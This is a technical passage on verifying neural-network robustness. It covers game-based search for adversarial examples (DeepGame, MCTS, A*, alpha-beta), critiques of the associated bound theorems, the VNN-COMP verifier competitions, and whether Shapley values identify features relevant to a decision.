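Wicker and colleagues took their features from SIFT (scale-invariant feature transform), a computer-vision algorithm that finds distinctive spots in an image. It blurs the image by different amounts and looks for places that are lighter or darker than their surroundings. Each place, called a keypoint, has a position, a size and a strength. The strength is higher if the keypoint persists at several levels of blur.

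Keypoints do not cover every pixel, so Wicker and colleagues place a bell curve over each keypoint, centred on its position and as wide as its size, and weight the curves by keypoint strength. The curves give every pixel a probability, highest near strong keypoints, and a random Player II draws pixels from this distribution. The formal rules also let Player II pick pixels far from the chosen keypoint, so the keypoint guides the search but every combination of changes remains possible.

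The method assumes that networks are sensitive where people see structure. Results on standard images moderately support this assumption. With one minute per image, the game found adversarial examples for handwritten digits by changing 14.1 input values on average. Two versions of JSMA, a gradient-based attack, needed 17 and 20, while Carlini and Wagner's optimisation-based attack needed 8.5.

The game's results were more striking on a network that had won a competition to recognise traffic lights in dashboard-camera pictures. Each picture contains 37,632 numbers, and changing an average of 4.85 of them was enough to alter the network's classification. Wicker and colleagues then took the pictures that the network had not classified as green, about 500 out of 1,000, and made it classify all of them as green with an average of 3.23 changes. Each search took about a fifth of a second.

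These attacks give only upper bounds on the maximum safe radius. Showing that no closer adversarial example exists would require exploring the whole game, which Wicker and colleagues estimate has about $1000^{20}$ states even for small images.

### The rules of DeepGame

In DeepGame, Player I may help or oppose Player II, who always looks for the nearest adversarial example. An opposing Player I resembles a defender who decides which part of the input the adversary can change.

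The features must now form a feature partition, so each input dimension belongs to exactly one feature. If features overlapped, Player II could reach the same pixel through several features, and restricting play to one feature would give less information about where the weakness is.

A game on an input $x$ then runs as follows.

1. Player I looks at the current input and picks a feature.
2. Player II picks some of the dimensions in that feature and moves each one up or down by $\tau$.
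3. If the new input is an adversarial example, the game ends, and its value is the distance from $x$.
4. If the new input is more than $d$ away from $x$, the game ends with a value just above $d$.
5. Otherwise, Player I picks again, and may pick the same feature or a different one.

Because every change is a multiple of $\tau$, all the inputs lie on a grid. If Player I cooperates, the value of the game is the distance to the nearest adversarial example on that grid, which is the grid's version of the maximum safe radius. This distance can exceed the true radius because there may be a closer adversarial example between grid points, but a Lipschitz constant bounds the difference.

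If Player I opposes, the value is the feature robustness. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) describes both values as forms of pointwise robustness, meaning robustness at a single input.

Feature robustness is easiest to calculate if Player II can make any change within the chosen feature in one turn. Let $r_\lambda$ be the distance to the nearest adversarial example that differs from $x$ only in feature $\lambda$, or a number just above $d$ if there is none within the limit. The feature robustness is then

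$$\max_\lambda r_\lambda.$$

Player I can guarantee this much by always picking the feature with the largest $r_\lambda$. Player II can prevent anything higher by finding the nearest adversarial example in whichever feature Player I picks first.

When steps are small, Player I can sometimes do better by switching features. Suppose that two pixels are separate features, that raising either by two steps changes the class, and that distance means the number of changed pixels. Changing either feature alone can then produce an adversarial example at distance 1. But Player I can pick the first pixel and, after Player II has raised it by one step, pick the second. By the time either pixel has risen two steps, both have changed, so the distance is 2. The largest $r_\lambda$ therefore equals the game's value only when Player I gains nothing by switching.

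### One image and three budgets

Wu and colleagues illustrate the two values with an image divided into four features, again measuring distance by the number of changed pixels. The maximum safe radius is 2, so two changes are enough if the adversary can place them anywhere. An adversary limited to one feature needs 3 changes in the first, 4 in the second, 3 in the third or 5 in the fourth, so the closest adversarial example must combine pixels from different features. The feature robustness is 5, because an opposing Player I picks the fourth feature.

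To interpret this number, they distinguish the game's search limit $d$ from a smaller budget $d'$, which is how much an adversary can change. This gives three cases.

| Limit $d$ | Budget $d'$ | Feature robustness | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Any, up to 4 | Just above 4 | The fourth feature has no adversarial example within the limit |
| 10 | 4 | 5 | The adversary fails if confined to the fourth feature, but can succeed in any other |
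| 10 | 6 | 5 | The adversary can succeed in every feature |

In the first two cases, a defender is safe if they can confine the adversary to the fourth feature. Otherwise the high feature robustness gives no protection, because an adversary with access to the whole image still needs only two changes. Feature robustness is never lower than the maximum safe radius and can be much higher, so reporting it as the robustness of the image would be misleading.

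It makes more sense when the features correspond to parts that someone could protect separately, such as the readings of different sensors. Even then, the four distances are more useful than their maximum. A designer who can protect only one sensor needs to know which are the weakest, and cannot tell from the maximum of 5 that two of the features fail after three changes.

### Scoring each dimension by its worst case

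DeepGame's experiments used SIFT and a second method of forming features that, unlike SIFT, depends on the network. The second method scores each input dimension by its effect on the output, ranks the dimensions by score, and divides the ranking into disjoint groups. Wu and colleagues' examples use ten groups. For a 28-by-28 image, ten nearly equal groups would have 78 or 79 pixels each.

The score is adapted from Ruan, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Global Robustness Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees*, who studied adversaries that change as few pixels as possible. Take a set $T$ of input dimensions, let them vary freely between 0 and 1, and hold all the others at their actual values. The sensitivity of $T$ is the largest fall in the network's confidence in its original class $c$:

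$$s(T)=f_c(x)-\min_{x'}f_c(x'),$$

where $x'$ ranges over the inputs that match $x$ outside $T$. To rank individual dimensions, one computes this with a single dimension in $T$ at a time.

Ruan and colleagues estimate the minimum by trying evenly spaced values. For 20 handwritten digits, scoring every pixel means solving 15,680 one-dimensional problems. Their main experiments use a spacing that gives four values per pixel, so this requires 62,720 altered images, which a graphics processor can run through the network in one batch. Scoring pairs of pixels is much harder, because a single digit has 306,936 pairs and trying 16 combinations of values for each requires about 4.9 million images.

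Single-pixel scores are still a good guide to where attacks succeed. Ruan and colleagues' attack applies the most damaging single-pixel changes in order of sensitivity until the class changes, then removes any that are unnecessary. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, it changed 2.62 pixels on average. Five rival methods, including DeepGame and a program by Wicker and colleagues, changed more. On handwritten digits, the attack was 357 times faster than Wicker and colleagues' program. Much of the speed came from batching, since the attack ran 38 times faster on the digits with a graphics processor than with an ordinary one.

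The score has two weaknesses. One is that, with more than two classes, a pixel that causes an error can have a lower sensitivity than one that doesn't. Suppose the confidences are 0.5 for the original class and 0.25 for each of two rivals. Changing pixel A gives 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, so the class stays the same. Changing pixel B gives 0.45, 0.5 and 0.05, which changes the class to the first rival even though pixel B has the lower sensitivity.

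For DeepGame, this can only put a pixel in a less useful group, since the game checks the class of every input it reaches. It matters more for Ruan and colleagues' lower bounds. After scoring all the sets of $t$ pixels, they check only whether the change with the largest fall in confidence alters the class. If it does not, they conclude that no change to $t$ pixels can alter it. With only pixels A and B, this would wrongly certify the image against single-pixel changes. The conclusion holds for two classes whose confidences add up to 1, apart from errors due to the spacing of the values. With more classes, the check would need to use the margin over each rival class.

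Sensitivity's other weakness is that it can miss redundant pixels. If either of two pixels is enough to preserve the network's answer, changing one alone may have no effect, and both then get a sensitivity of zero. The right gloves likewise scored zero when each player's score was what the full group would lose if that player left. Sensitivity measures the effect of changing one dimension while the others stay fixed, so it can't detect a vulnerability that appears only when several change together.

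### Replacing sensitivity with Shapley values

Wu and colleagues cite SHAP as a general way to score input dimensions, but they did not use it in their experiments. Ruan and colleagues also compare their sensitivity score with the contributions of players in a cooperative game, but the score is not a Shapley value. In the small network at $(1,1,1)$, using the output as the confidence, setting $x_1$ or $x_2$ to 0 lowers the output by 1, and setting $x_3$ to 0 lowers it by 0.5. The sensitivities add up to 2.5, although the output is only 1.5, because setting either $x_1$ or $x_2$ to 0 removes the same unit of output, which is counted twice.

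Using Shapley values would mean treating each input dimension as a player and the class score, or its margin over a rival class, as the payoff. The rest of the procedure would stay the same, since the game uses only a ranking of the dimensions. Shapley values would give redundant pixels some credit, as they do the right gloves in the glove game.

The choice of baseline would cause more trouble. Most pixels in pictures of handwritten digits are black, and with an all-black baseline they would all tie at zero in the ranking. An adversary can still brighten a black pixel, which the sensitivity score accounts for by letting each pixel take any value. Using many real images as baselines and averaging the results would break most of the ties, but it would require many more runs of the network.

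Unlike sensitivities, Shapley values can also be negative. A pixel with a large negative value counts against the current class, and an adversary may be able to strengthen its effect. Ranking by signed value puts this pixel at the bottom, while ranking by absolute value puts it near the top. Neither ranking is wrong, but they produce different partitions.

The table below compares the approximate computation needed for one digit with 784 pixels. The regression row uses LeverageSHAP's setting of ten payoffs per player, which Musco and Witter tested on tabular data rather than images, so its accuracy here is uncertain.

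| Score | Runs of the network |
|---|---|
| Sensitivity, four values per pixel | 3,136 |
| Shapley values by regression, one baseline | 7,840 |
| Shapley values from 1,000 random orders, one baseline | About 784,000 |
| Shapley values by regression, 100 baseline images | 784,000 |

A rough Shapley ranking is therefore feasible to compute, and it may be good enough, because an error matters only if it moves a pixel into a different group. Scoring superpixels would reduce the computation further, but they already divide the image into disjoint patches and could serve as features without any scores. They would also keep each feature in one place, whereas groups formed from a ranking scatter across the image, since pixels with similar scores may be far apart. This scattering makes it harder to say what protecting a group would mean.

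### What the partition changes

The grid's maximum safe radius is the same for any partition, even a random one. Cooperating players can reach the nearest adversarial example on the grid by making the necessary changes one feature at a time, moving each value steadily towards its target. No intermediate input is farther from the original than the final one, so the game cannot stop for exceeding the distance limit. If an intermediate input is itself adversarial, the players lose nothing by stopping there.

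The partition affects how long the search takes and can completely change the feature robustness. In the small network, for example, the prediction at $(1,1,1)$ stops being positive when the output falls below 0.75. Lowering all three inputs by $\delta$ reduces the output to $1.5-2.5\delta$, so the safe radius in the $L_\infty$ distance is 0.3. The prediction is still positive at exactly 0.3, but any larger change can alter it. Lowering $x_1$ or $x_2$ alone requires a change of 0.75 to reach the same threshold. Lowering $x_3$ alone never changes the prediction, because the output is still 1 when $x_3$ reaches 0.

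Three inputs can be partitioned in only five ways. The last two columns of the table are for steps of 0.1. With that step size, the nearest adversarial example on the grid is 0.4 away. The columns show the fewest turns that cooperating players need to reach an adversarial example at that distance, and the number of move sequences of that length, ignoring the limits on input values.

| Feature partition | Distance needed within each feature | Feature robustness | Fewest turns | Move sequences |
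|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\{x_1,x_2,x_3\}$ | 0.3 | 0.3 | 4 | 456,976 |
| $\{x_1,x_2\},\{x_3\}$ | 0.375; impossible | Above any limit | 4 | 10,000 |
| $\{x_1,x_3\},\{x_2\}$ | 0.5; 0.75 | 0.75 | 6 | 1,000,000 |
| $\{x_2,x_3\},\{x_1\}$ | 0.5; 0.75 | 0.75 | 6 | 1,000,000 |
| $\{x_1\},\{x_2\},\{x_3\}$ | 0.75; 0.75; impossible | Above any limit | 8 | 1,679,616 |

Larger features allow shorter plays because Player II can change more dimensions at once, but they also give Player II more possible moves. A feature with three dimensions has 26 moves, since each dimension can go up, go down or stay the same, and at least one must change. Grouping $x_1$ and $x_2$ works best here because those two inputs can change the answer without $x_3$, so the players need only four turns, with ten possible moves on each. A practical search would merge the many sequences that lead to the same input, which would narrow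 the differences between groupings.

Ranking the features by sensitivity finds this partition. The scores are 1, 1 and 0.5, so a cut after the second place separates $x_3$ from the other two. With a baseline of 0.5, the Shapley values of the output are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.25, which give the same partition. With an all-zero baseline, however, all three Shapley values are 0.5, so the order of the features is arbitrary. The same cut could then produce any of the three two-feature partitions in the table, and the feature robustness could be 0.75 or exceed any limit.

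Grouping input dimensions by influence makes the search easiest but makes feature robustness least informative, because the least influential dimensions end up in one feature and an opposing Player I picks that feature. In a large image, that feature may contain mostly background pixels, and a high feature robustness would then show only that the background is hard to exploit. Mixing strong and weak dimensions lowers feature robustness, as pairing $x_3$ with $x_1$ does here. Two networks' feature robustness is therefore comparable only if both games use the same partition, and ranking the dimensions separately for each network will usually produce different partitions.

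## Solving the verification game and reading its bounds

Trying every sequence of moves would solve a very small verification game exactly, but this is infeasible for an image because the number of positions grows exponentially with the number of input dimensions. DeepGame therefore bounds the game's value from both sides. One search lowers the upper bound by finding adversarial examples closer and closer to the original input. Another raises the lower bound by working outwards from that input and ruling out adversarial examples at increasing distances. Either search can stop at any time and still return a bound.

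### Monte Carlo tree search for upper bounds

Game-playing programs use Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) for games that are too large to search completely. It plays many partly random games and spends more time on moves that have worked well. In DeepGame, the root of the search tree is the original image. The branches from the root are the features that Player I can pick, and the branches below those are Player II's changes. Each node stores the number of plays that have passed through it, the sum of their final distances, and the best input found so far.

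One round of the search has four steps.

1. The program moves down from the root, choosing a branch at each node, until it reaches a node with no branches.
2. It adds the possible next moves from that node to the tree.
3. From each new node it plays at random until it reaches an adversarial example or exceeds the distance limit.
4. It adds the final distance and one visit to every node on the way back to the root, and updates the best inputs.

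The choice in the first step must balance moves that have done well against moves that the program has hardly tried. Let $d$ be the distance limit, $N$ the number of visits to the current node, $n$ the number of visits to one of its branches, and $r$ the sum of the final distances recorded there. The weight of the branch is

$$\frac{d\,n}{r}+\sqrt{\frac{2\ln N}{n}}.$$

The first term is large if plays through the branch ended close to the original image, and the second is large if few plays have gone through it. Suppose the limit is 10 and the program has visited a node 20 times. It picked feature A 15 times, with an average final distance of 5, and feature B five times, with an average of 8. The weights are 2.63 and 2.34. Many versions of MCTS would pick A next, but DeepGame picks at random in proportion to the weights, so B has a 47% chance.

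In the cooperative game, the upper bound needs no Lipschitz constant. Wu and colleagues prove that MCTS finds the grid's exact value once it has explored the complete tree, but this never happens for an image. The program stops after a time limit or a set number of rounds without improvement, and neither rule measures how close the bound is to the true radius.

When Player I opposes Player II, Wu and colleagues use the same search, except that Player I's nodes keep the largest distance among their branches. They claim that the result is again an upper bound, but it can fall below the game's value, because a Player I who moves at random can blunder and let Player II succeed at a shorter distance than best play would allow. The simpler measure $\max_\lambda r_\lambda$, the largest of the distances that Player II needs within single features, does have a sound upper bound. Computing it requires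 an adversarial example inside every feature, and the bound is the largest of their distances.

### A* search for lower bounds on the safe radius

A* (pronounced "A star") is a standard algorithm for finding shortest routes. On a road map, it keeps a list of partial routes and always extends the one with the lowest estimated total, which is the distance covered so far plus an estimate of the distance left, called the heuristic. A heuristic is admissible if it is never too high. When A* selects a route that reaches the destination, every other route on the list has an estimated total at least as long, so if the heuristic is admissible, none of them can turn out shorter.

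In DeepGame's version, the places on the map are altered images and the destination is any adversarial example. The heuristic comes from the Lipschitz argument for a single input. If an altered image $x'$ has class $c$, and $g(x')$ is its margin over the closest rival, then no input with a different class lies nearer to $x'$ than

$$h(x')=\frac{g(x')}{\max_{c'\neq c}(L_c+L_{c'})}.$$

With a margin of 0.9 and a Lipschitz constant of 10 for each class, $h$ is $0.9/(10+10)=0.045$. If the margin shrinks to 0.2, $h$ falls to 0.01. Among images equally far from the original, the search therefore extends the one with the smallest margin first.

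Adding the two distances is correct for $L_1$, as long as each pixel keeps moving in one direction. For $L_2$ the total can be too high, because the game uses the straight-line distance from the original image to the adversarial example, not the length of the route. Suppose the class changes when two pixels have risen by two steps in total. After one step in the first pixel, the image is 1 step from the original and at least 0.707 steps from any change of class, so the estimated total can be 1.707. One further step, in the second pixel, produces an adversarial example at a distance of only $\sqrt2$, or 1.414. Treating the two distances as the short sides of a right-angled triangle would avoid the problem, since $\sqrt{1^2+0.707^2}$ is 1.22, which is below 1.414.

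DeepGame searches the tree level by level, so it can report a lower bound before the search finishes. Once it has examined every image reachable in $m$ moves and found no adversarial example, it takes the distance of that level as the bound. Wu and colleagues justify this by saying that all images on a level are equally far from the original, but this is again false for $L_2$. Two steps of size $t$ give a distance of $2t$ if they change the same pixel and $\sqrt2\,t$ if they change different ones. The valid $L_2$ bound is the smallest distance on the level, $\sqrt m\,t$. Even a search through 100 levels, which would be enormous, rules out adversarial examples on the grid only up to an $L_2$ distance of $10t$.

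### Alpha-beta pruning for lower bounds on feature robustness

When Player I opposes Player II, the search must alternate between maximizing the distance for Player I and minimizing it for Player II. Alpha-beta pruning does this while skipping moves that cannot affect the result. Alpha is the largest distance that Player I can already guarantee, and beta is the shortest distance that Player II has found in the feature being examined. Once beta is no larger than alpha, the program can abandon that feature.

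For example, in the image with four features, Player II needs to change 3, 4, 3 and 5 pixels respectively. Alpha is 3 after the program searches the first feature and 4 after the second. In the third feature, Player II finds an adversarial example with three changes. Player I would never pick this feature, since the second guarantees 4, so the program skips the rest of it. The fourth feature raises alpha to 5, which is the answer. Alpha is a valid lower bound throughout because Player I can always choose the best feature examined so far.

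Pruning saves work mainly in weak features, where the search finds an adversarial example early. To show that a feature needs four changes, the program must rule out every set of three. A feature of 78 pixels has 76,076 such sets, or 608,608 combinations if each pixel can move one step up or down. Feature robustness depends on the strongest feature, where pruning helps least.

### From grid points to all inputs

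These lower bounds cover only images on the grid, and an adversarial example may lie between grid points. Wu and colleagues address this with a theorem about the grid's cells. In $n$ dimensions with step $t$, every point in a cell is within half the cell's diagonal, $t\sqrt{n}/2$, of its nearest corner.

| Distance | Half the diagonal | For 784 pixels and steps of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| $L_1$ | $nt/2$ | 39.2 |
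| $L_2$ | $t\sqrt n/2$ | 1.4 |
| $L_\infty$ | $t/2$ | 0.05 |

Write $\beta$ for half the diagonal, $r^*$ for the maximum safe radius and $r_{\text{grid}}$ for the distance to the nearest adversarial example on the grid. The theorem requires that $h(x')\ge\beta$ at every grid point $x'$ within the limit $d$, and concludes that

$$r_{\text{grid}}-\beta\;\le\;r^*\;\le\;r_{\text{grid}}.$$

The upper bound always holds because the adversarial examples on the grid are a subset of all adversarial examples. For the lower bound, the grid point closest to the nearest adversarial example overall is at most $\beta$ away from it. The condition on $h$ means the class cannot change over that distance, so this grid point is also adversarial, and its distance from the original input is at most $r^*+\beta$.

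Without the condition, subtracting $\beta$ can give a false guarantee. In the small network at $(1,1,1)$, the safe radius for $L_\infty$ is 0.3, but with steps of 0.1 the nearest adversarial example on the grid is 0.4 away. Subtracting half a cell gives 0.35, which is larger than the true radius. The theorem does not apply here because its condition fails at the grid point $(0.7,0.7,0.7)$. The output there equals the threshold of 0.75, so the margin is zero and $h$ is too.

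The condition is so strong that it almost excludes the case the theorem is meant for. For $L_2$ with four or more dimensions, $\beta$ is at least one step long, and for a 784-pixel image it is 14 steps. The original image is correctly classified, so the condition guarantees that everything within $\beta$ of it is too, including the neighbouring grid points. The same argument applies to each of those neighbours in turn, until it covers every grid point within $d$. If the condition holds, the grid therefore contains no adversarial example within $d$.

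The theorem can thus certify that an input is safe out to $d-\beta$, but for $L_2$ it can never bound a radius smaller than $d$ on both sides. This follows from Wu and colleagues' definitions, although they present the theorem as an error bound on the radius that the game finds. Their matching theorem for feature robustness requires the same condition, so it has the same limitation.

For $L_\infty$, $\beta$ is only half a step, so the argument from neighbour to neighbour no longer works, but the margins give almost the same result. Suppose two neighbouring grid points had different classes, A and B. The condition would require a margin of at least $(t/2)(L_A+L_B)$ in favour of A at one point and in favour of B at the other. Over a move of length $t$, the difference between the two confidences would then have to change by at least $t(L_A+L_B)$, which is also the most that the Lipschitz constants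 allow. The network would have to change at this maximum rate all the way, which is impossible if either constant is even slightly loose.

Part of the proof uses a weaker condition, that no misclassified input lies within $\beta$ of a correctly classified grid point. For $L_\infty$, this allows an adversarial grid point next to a correct one, and so a true bracket of half a step. But the condition covers inputs between grid points, so running the network on the grid isn't enough to check it.

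A workable procedure is to certify a smaller ball and take the upper bound from an adversarial example outside it. In the small network, with steps of 0.1 and a limit of 0.2, every grid point has a margin of at least 0.25, and the condition requires only 0.125, which is half a step times the output's Lipschitz constant of 2.5. The theorem certifies a radius of 0.15, and the adversarial example on the grid gives an upper bound of 0.4. With steps of 0.01 and a limit of 0.29, the bounds tighten to 0.285 and 0.31, but the number of grid points to check rises from 27 to 27,000.

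For images, this takes too much computation to be practical. With 784 pixels, a margin of 0.9 and constants of 10 and 10, the condition at the original image alone requires $14t\le0.045$, or steps of at most 0.0032. Neighbouring grey levels in an ordinary image are further apart than that, at 0.0039. Grid points with smaller margins would need even finer steps. The original image's margin guarantees a safe distance of 0.045 without any search.

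### DeepGame's bounds in practice

In the experiments Wu and colleagues published in 2018, the gaps between the bounds were large. For one image of a handwritten 4, MCTS gave an upper bound of 2.84 in $L_2$ distance, and A* gave a lower bound of 0.012. Turning eight pixels from black to white gives a distance of 2.83, and changing one pixel by three grey levels gives about 0.012. The true radius could be anywhere between the two bounds, which differ by a factor of about 240.

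The search for the lower bound was probably not worth the computation. If the network's margin on the image is close to 1, dividing it by 83, the sum of the two Lipschitz constants, proves a radius of about 0.012. A* needed minutes per round at first and hours once the tree had grown. Its result extends to the images between grid points only if the margin condition holds, which, as shown above, requires extremely small steps.

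Wu and colleagues tested how the gap depends on the number of dimensions by dividing the same image into ten features and letting the players change two of them, then three, up to all ten. Each time they ran ten rounds of MCTS and 1,000 of A*. The gap widened as they added features, which is expected because the game grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

The feature robustness experiment used a small colour photograph of a ship, again with ten features. After three rounds, the lower bound was 0.48 and the upper bound was 1.75. The upper bound started at 2.38 in the fourth feature, then fell to 1.94 in the eighth and 1.75 in the ninth, as MCTS found closer adversarial examples in whichever feature had seemed most robust. In each of the three most sensitive features, changing a single value was enough to cause an error.

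On a "speed limit 70" sign, MCTS found no adversarial example in at least one feature, which Wu and colleagues count as a win for Player I. But a failed search doesn't prove that no adversarial example exists. A proof would require completing the lower-bound search of that feature and validly extending the result from the grid to all inputs.

DeepGame did better as an attack. The table compares it with five other programs on the first 1,000 test images of each dataset, excluding those the network already misclassified. Each program had ten minutes, and the distance is the average number of changed pixels. L0-TRE is the attack by Ruan and colleagues, SafeCV is the earlier game by Wicker and colleagues, and DLV is a verifier that searches a network layer by layer.

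| Program | Digits: pixels changed | Digits: seconds | CIFAR-10: pixels changed | CIFAR-10: seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepGame | 6.11 | 4.06 | 2.86 | 5.12 |
| Carlini and Wagner | 7.07 | 17.06 | 3.52 | 15.61 |
| L0-TRE | 10.85 | 0.17 | 2.62 | 0.25 |
| DLV | 13.02 | 180.79 | 3.52 | 157.72 |
| SafeCV | 27.96 | 12.37 | 9.19 | 26.31 |
| JSMA | 33.86 | 3.16 | 19.61 | 0.79 |

DeepGame changed the fewest pixels on the digits and took about a quarter as long as Carlini and Wagner's attack. On CIFAR-10, L0-TRE changed fewer pixels and was about 20 times faster. Rankings like these depend on the network and the settings. For instance, SafeCV changed 14.1 values per digit in its own paper's test, about half as many as in this comparison.

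None of DeepGame's figures in this table comes with a guarantee. Wu and colleagues obtained them using A* with an enlarged heuristic, which steers the search towards images with small margins. This makes the heuristic inadmissible, so the search finds adversarial examples faster but cannot prove that it has found the nearest. They also used a step of 1, the full range of a pixel. In a later version of the paper, they note that their theory does not extend to counting changed pixels. They also repeat Wicker and colleagues' result for the traffic-light network, which is likewise only an upper bound.

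### Extensions to video and text

*Robustness Guarantees for Deep Neural Networks on Videos* (Wu and Kwiatkowska, 2019) adapted the cooperative game to networks that recognise actions in short clips. The features are optical flows, which record how each part of the picture appears to move from one frame to the next. Player I picks the flow between two frames, and Player II changes values within it. Distances are measured between flows rather than pixels.

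They changed both search methods. For the upper bound, they used a search that follows the network's gradients, which took about 30 minutes per frame. For the lower bound, they kept A* but replaced the confidence margin with the width of a grid cell as the heuristic. Because this width is the same for every position, it doesn't affect the order of the search, which goes through positions by their distance from the original.

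For a clip of a hammer throw, the upper bound on the $L_2$ distance was 5,670.31 after 20 rounds, and the lower bound was 52.95 after 1,000 rounds. The upper bound is about 107 times the lower bound, which is a smaller ratio than for the handwritten 4 but still very large. For changes in the brightness of whole frames, the lower bound reached 548.68 after only ten rounds. The search covers more distance per round in this case because a uniform brightness change leaves the adversary far fewer options than separate changes to every value.

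Wu and Kwiatkowska's proof that changes within the lower bound are "absolutely safe" is missing a step. The Lipschitz constants limit how fast the network's output changes as the video changes, but the grid consists of changes to the flows. The size of the video change that corresponds to a given flow change depends on the method used to extract the flows. The paper does not specify this relation, so nobody can tell whether the grid is fine enough.

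The version for text moved further from the game. *Assessing Robustness of Text Classification through Maximal Safe Radius Computation* (La Malfa, Wu and colleagues, 2020) studied networks that classify film reviews and news articles. Such a network represents each word as a list of numbers, called an embedding, and the safe radius is a distance between embeddings. MCTS still supplies the upper bound. The first level of its tree replaces one word, the second replaces two, and the search favours replacements that most reduce the network's confidence. Replacements come from the nearest 1,000 or 10,000 words, and the search discards those that don't fit the grammar. In one example, replacing "U.S." with "China" moved a technology story into the world news category.

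For the lower bound, La Malfa and colleagues replaced A* with bound propagation, using two existing tools, CNN-Cert and POPQORN, which need no Lipschitz constant. To test changes to particular words, they held the other words fixed and propagated bounds only for the chosen ones.

For some film reviews, the lower bound was larger than the greatest possible distance between two embeddings, so replacing any single word, even with one that made no sense, could not change the classification. This result is much stronger than any of DeepGame's lower bounds, though it applies to fairly simple networks and single-word changes.

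### Robustness verifiers in 2025 and 2026

Since 2020, an annual competition has compared verifiers on common problems. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes an edition with standard file formats and equal-cost hardware, in which teams fixed their tools' settings before seeing the final tests. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the next edition kept the common formats and equal-cost hardware. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample and nothing if it runs out of time. It loses 150 points for a wrong answer, which discourages guessing.

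α,β-CROWN won in 2026, ahead of Vibecheck and PyRAT. It combines linear bound propagation with branch and bound, splitting the problem into cases wherever the bounds are too loose, much as VeriSHAP does with coalitions. It also tightens the linear bounds by gradient ascent and runs many cases at once on a graphics processor. For smaller networks, it can use an exact optimisation program.

A verifier of this kind solves a narrower problem than DeepGame does. Given a network, an input and a fixed perturbation size, it tries either to prove that the network's answer cannot change or to find a counterexample. Repeated runs can locate the safe radius. For example, testing 0.05 first and then repeatedly halving the remaining interval finds a radius between 0 and 0.1 to within 0.001 in seven runs. If some runs time out, the result is a wider interval between the largest size proved safe and the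 smallest one with a counterexample.

The networks have also grown. In 2018 Wu and colleagues described an exact constraint solver as able to handle networks with 300 ReLU units. The competition's 2026 problem sets included aircraft collision-avoidance networks of that size, on which researchers tested early verifiers, but also a vision transformer and VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million parameters. Tools may not be able to verify a network in the competition for every input or for large perturbations. Difficulty depends on the size of the perturbation, how the network was trained, and the number of parameters.

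Rounding remains a weakness in these proofs. Many verifiers treat arithmetic as exact, but a network's output varies slightly with the hardware and software. The small network's output at $(0.7,0.7,0.7)$ is exactly on the threshold, so two correct programs could give different verdicts. In 2026 the organisers therefore stopped accepting counterexamples slightly outside the permitted inputs. A counterexample whose output misses the required condition by at most 0.0001 still earns its points, but it no longer counts as evidence that another tool's proof is wrong.

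α,β-CROWN does not use the two-player game, but some of the game's search techniques are still used in other tools. ACT, which came tenth of 13 tools, combines bounds and case splitting with MCTS and other methods for deciding what to explore. A feature partition can also be used without a game, because a verifier can let the dimensions of one feature vary and hold the rest fixed, as La Malfa and colleagues did with words. Repeating this for each feature gives bounds on all the within-feature distances and also covers the inputs between grid points.

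## Whether Shapley values find the features that can change a decision

Anyone who uses Shapley values to direct verification assumes that the features with high scores are the ones an attacker can exploit. In published tests this holds for most inputs, but it fails completely for some small classifiers. If the verifier uses the scores only to choose which features to search first, a bad ranking just wastes time, because every partition of the input gives the same maximum safe radius on the grid. But a bad ranking can make the result wrong if the verifier uses it to leave features out of the proof.

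### Features that a decision depends on

Testing the assumption requires a definition of "can change a decision" that does not involve Shapley values. Logic supplies one. A set of features $S$ forces the prediction at $x$ if

$$\text{class}(x')=\text{class}(x)\quad\text{for every input }x'\text{ with }x'_S=x_S.$$

An abductive explanation is a set of features that forces the prediction and contains no smaller set that also does. A feature is relevant if it occurs in at least one abductive explanation, and irrelevant otherwise.

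In the small network, the prediction at $(1,1,1)$ is positive because the output is at least 0.75. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ stay at 1, the output is at least 1 whatever $x_3$ is, so these two features guarantee a positive prediction. No other pair does. For instance, if $x_1$ and $x_3$ stay at 1, the output falls to 0.5 when $x_2$ is 0. The only abductive explanation is therefore $\{x_1,x_2\}$, and $x_3$ is irrelevant. Yet all three features have a Shapley value of 0.5 with an all-zero baseline.

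The choice of payoff caused the mismatch here. If the payoff is the decision instead of the output, the Shapley values are 0.5, 0.5 and 0, which agree with relevance.

*Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) connects relevance to adversarial examples. If an attacker can set features to any values, a successful attack must change at least one feature in every abductive explanation, since an explanation left intact would still force the original class. An attack is minimal if no attack that changes only some of the same features would succeed. The paper proves that minimal attacks never change an irrelevant feature, and that every relevant feature is changed in at least one of them. The small network has two minimal attacks, one on $x_1$ and one on $x_2$.

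### Irrelevant features can still matter nearby

The theorem is about which features an attacker changes, not by how much. A verifier that uses the $L_\infty$ distance solves a different problem, because its attacker can change every feature, but only slightly.

In the small network, the safe radius for this distance is 0.3. A verifier that held $x_3$ fixed because it is irrelevant would report 0.375, the distance needed to change the decision when only $x_1$ and $x_2$ can change. That radius is too large, so the proof would be wrong. Fixing $x_3$ because its Shapley value for the decision was zero would lead to the same mistake.

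Restricting the definition of relevance to nearby inputs removes the problem. If no feature can change by more than 0.31, holding any one of the three at 1 is enough to keep the prediction positive. Each feature is then an abductive explanation by itself, so all three are relevant. A feature's irrelevance can justify leaving it out of a proof only if relevance is defined with the same distance limit as the proof.

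### Classifiers that defeat the scores

Exact Shapley values can disagree with relevance even when the payoff is based on the decision. Xuanxiang Huang and Joao Marques-Silva began publishing examples in 2023, using classifiers that output a decision of 0 or 1. Their payoff is the average output when the absent features take every possible combination of values with equal probability. The features are independent, so marginal and conditional Shapley values are the same.

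*Explainability is NOT a Game* (Marques-Silva and Huang, 2023) gives the example of a decision tree with four yes-or-no features. The tree outputs 1 if feature 1 is 0 and exactly one of the other three is 1, and outputs 0 otherwise. At $(0,0,0,0)$ the output is 0, and it stays 0 for either value of feature 1 as long as features 2, 3 and 4 are 0. The only abductive explanation is $\{2,3,4\}$, so feature 1 is irrelevant.

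Feature 1 nevertheless has the largest Shapley value of the four features in absolute terms. The table shows what it adds to coalitions of each size, and each size has the same total weight.

| Feature 1 joins | Average output before | Average output after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
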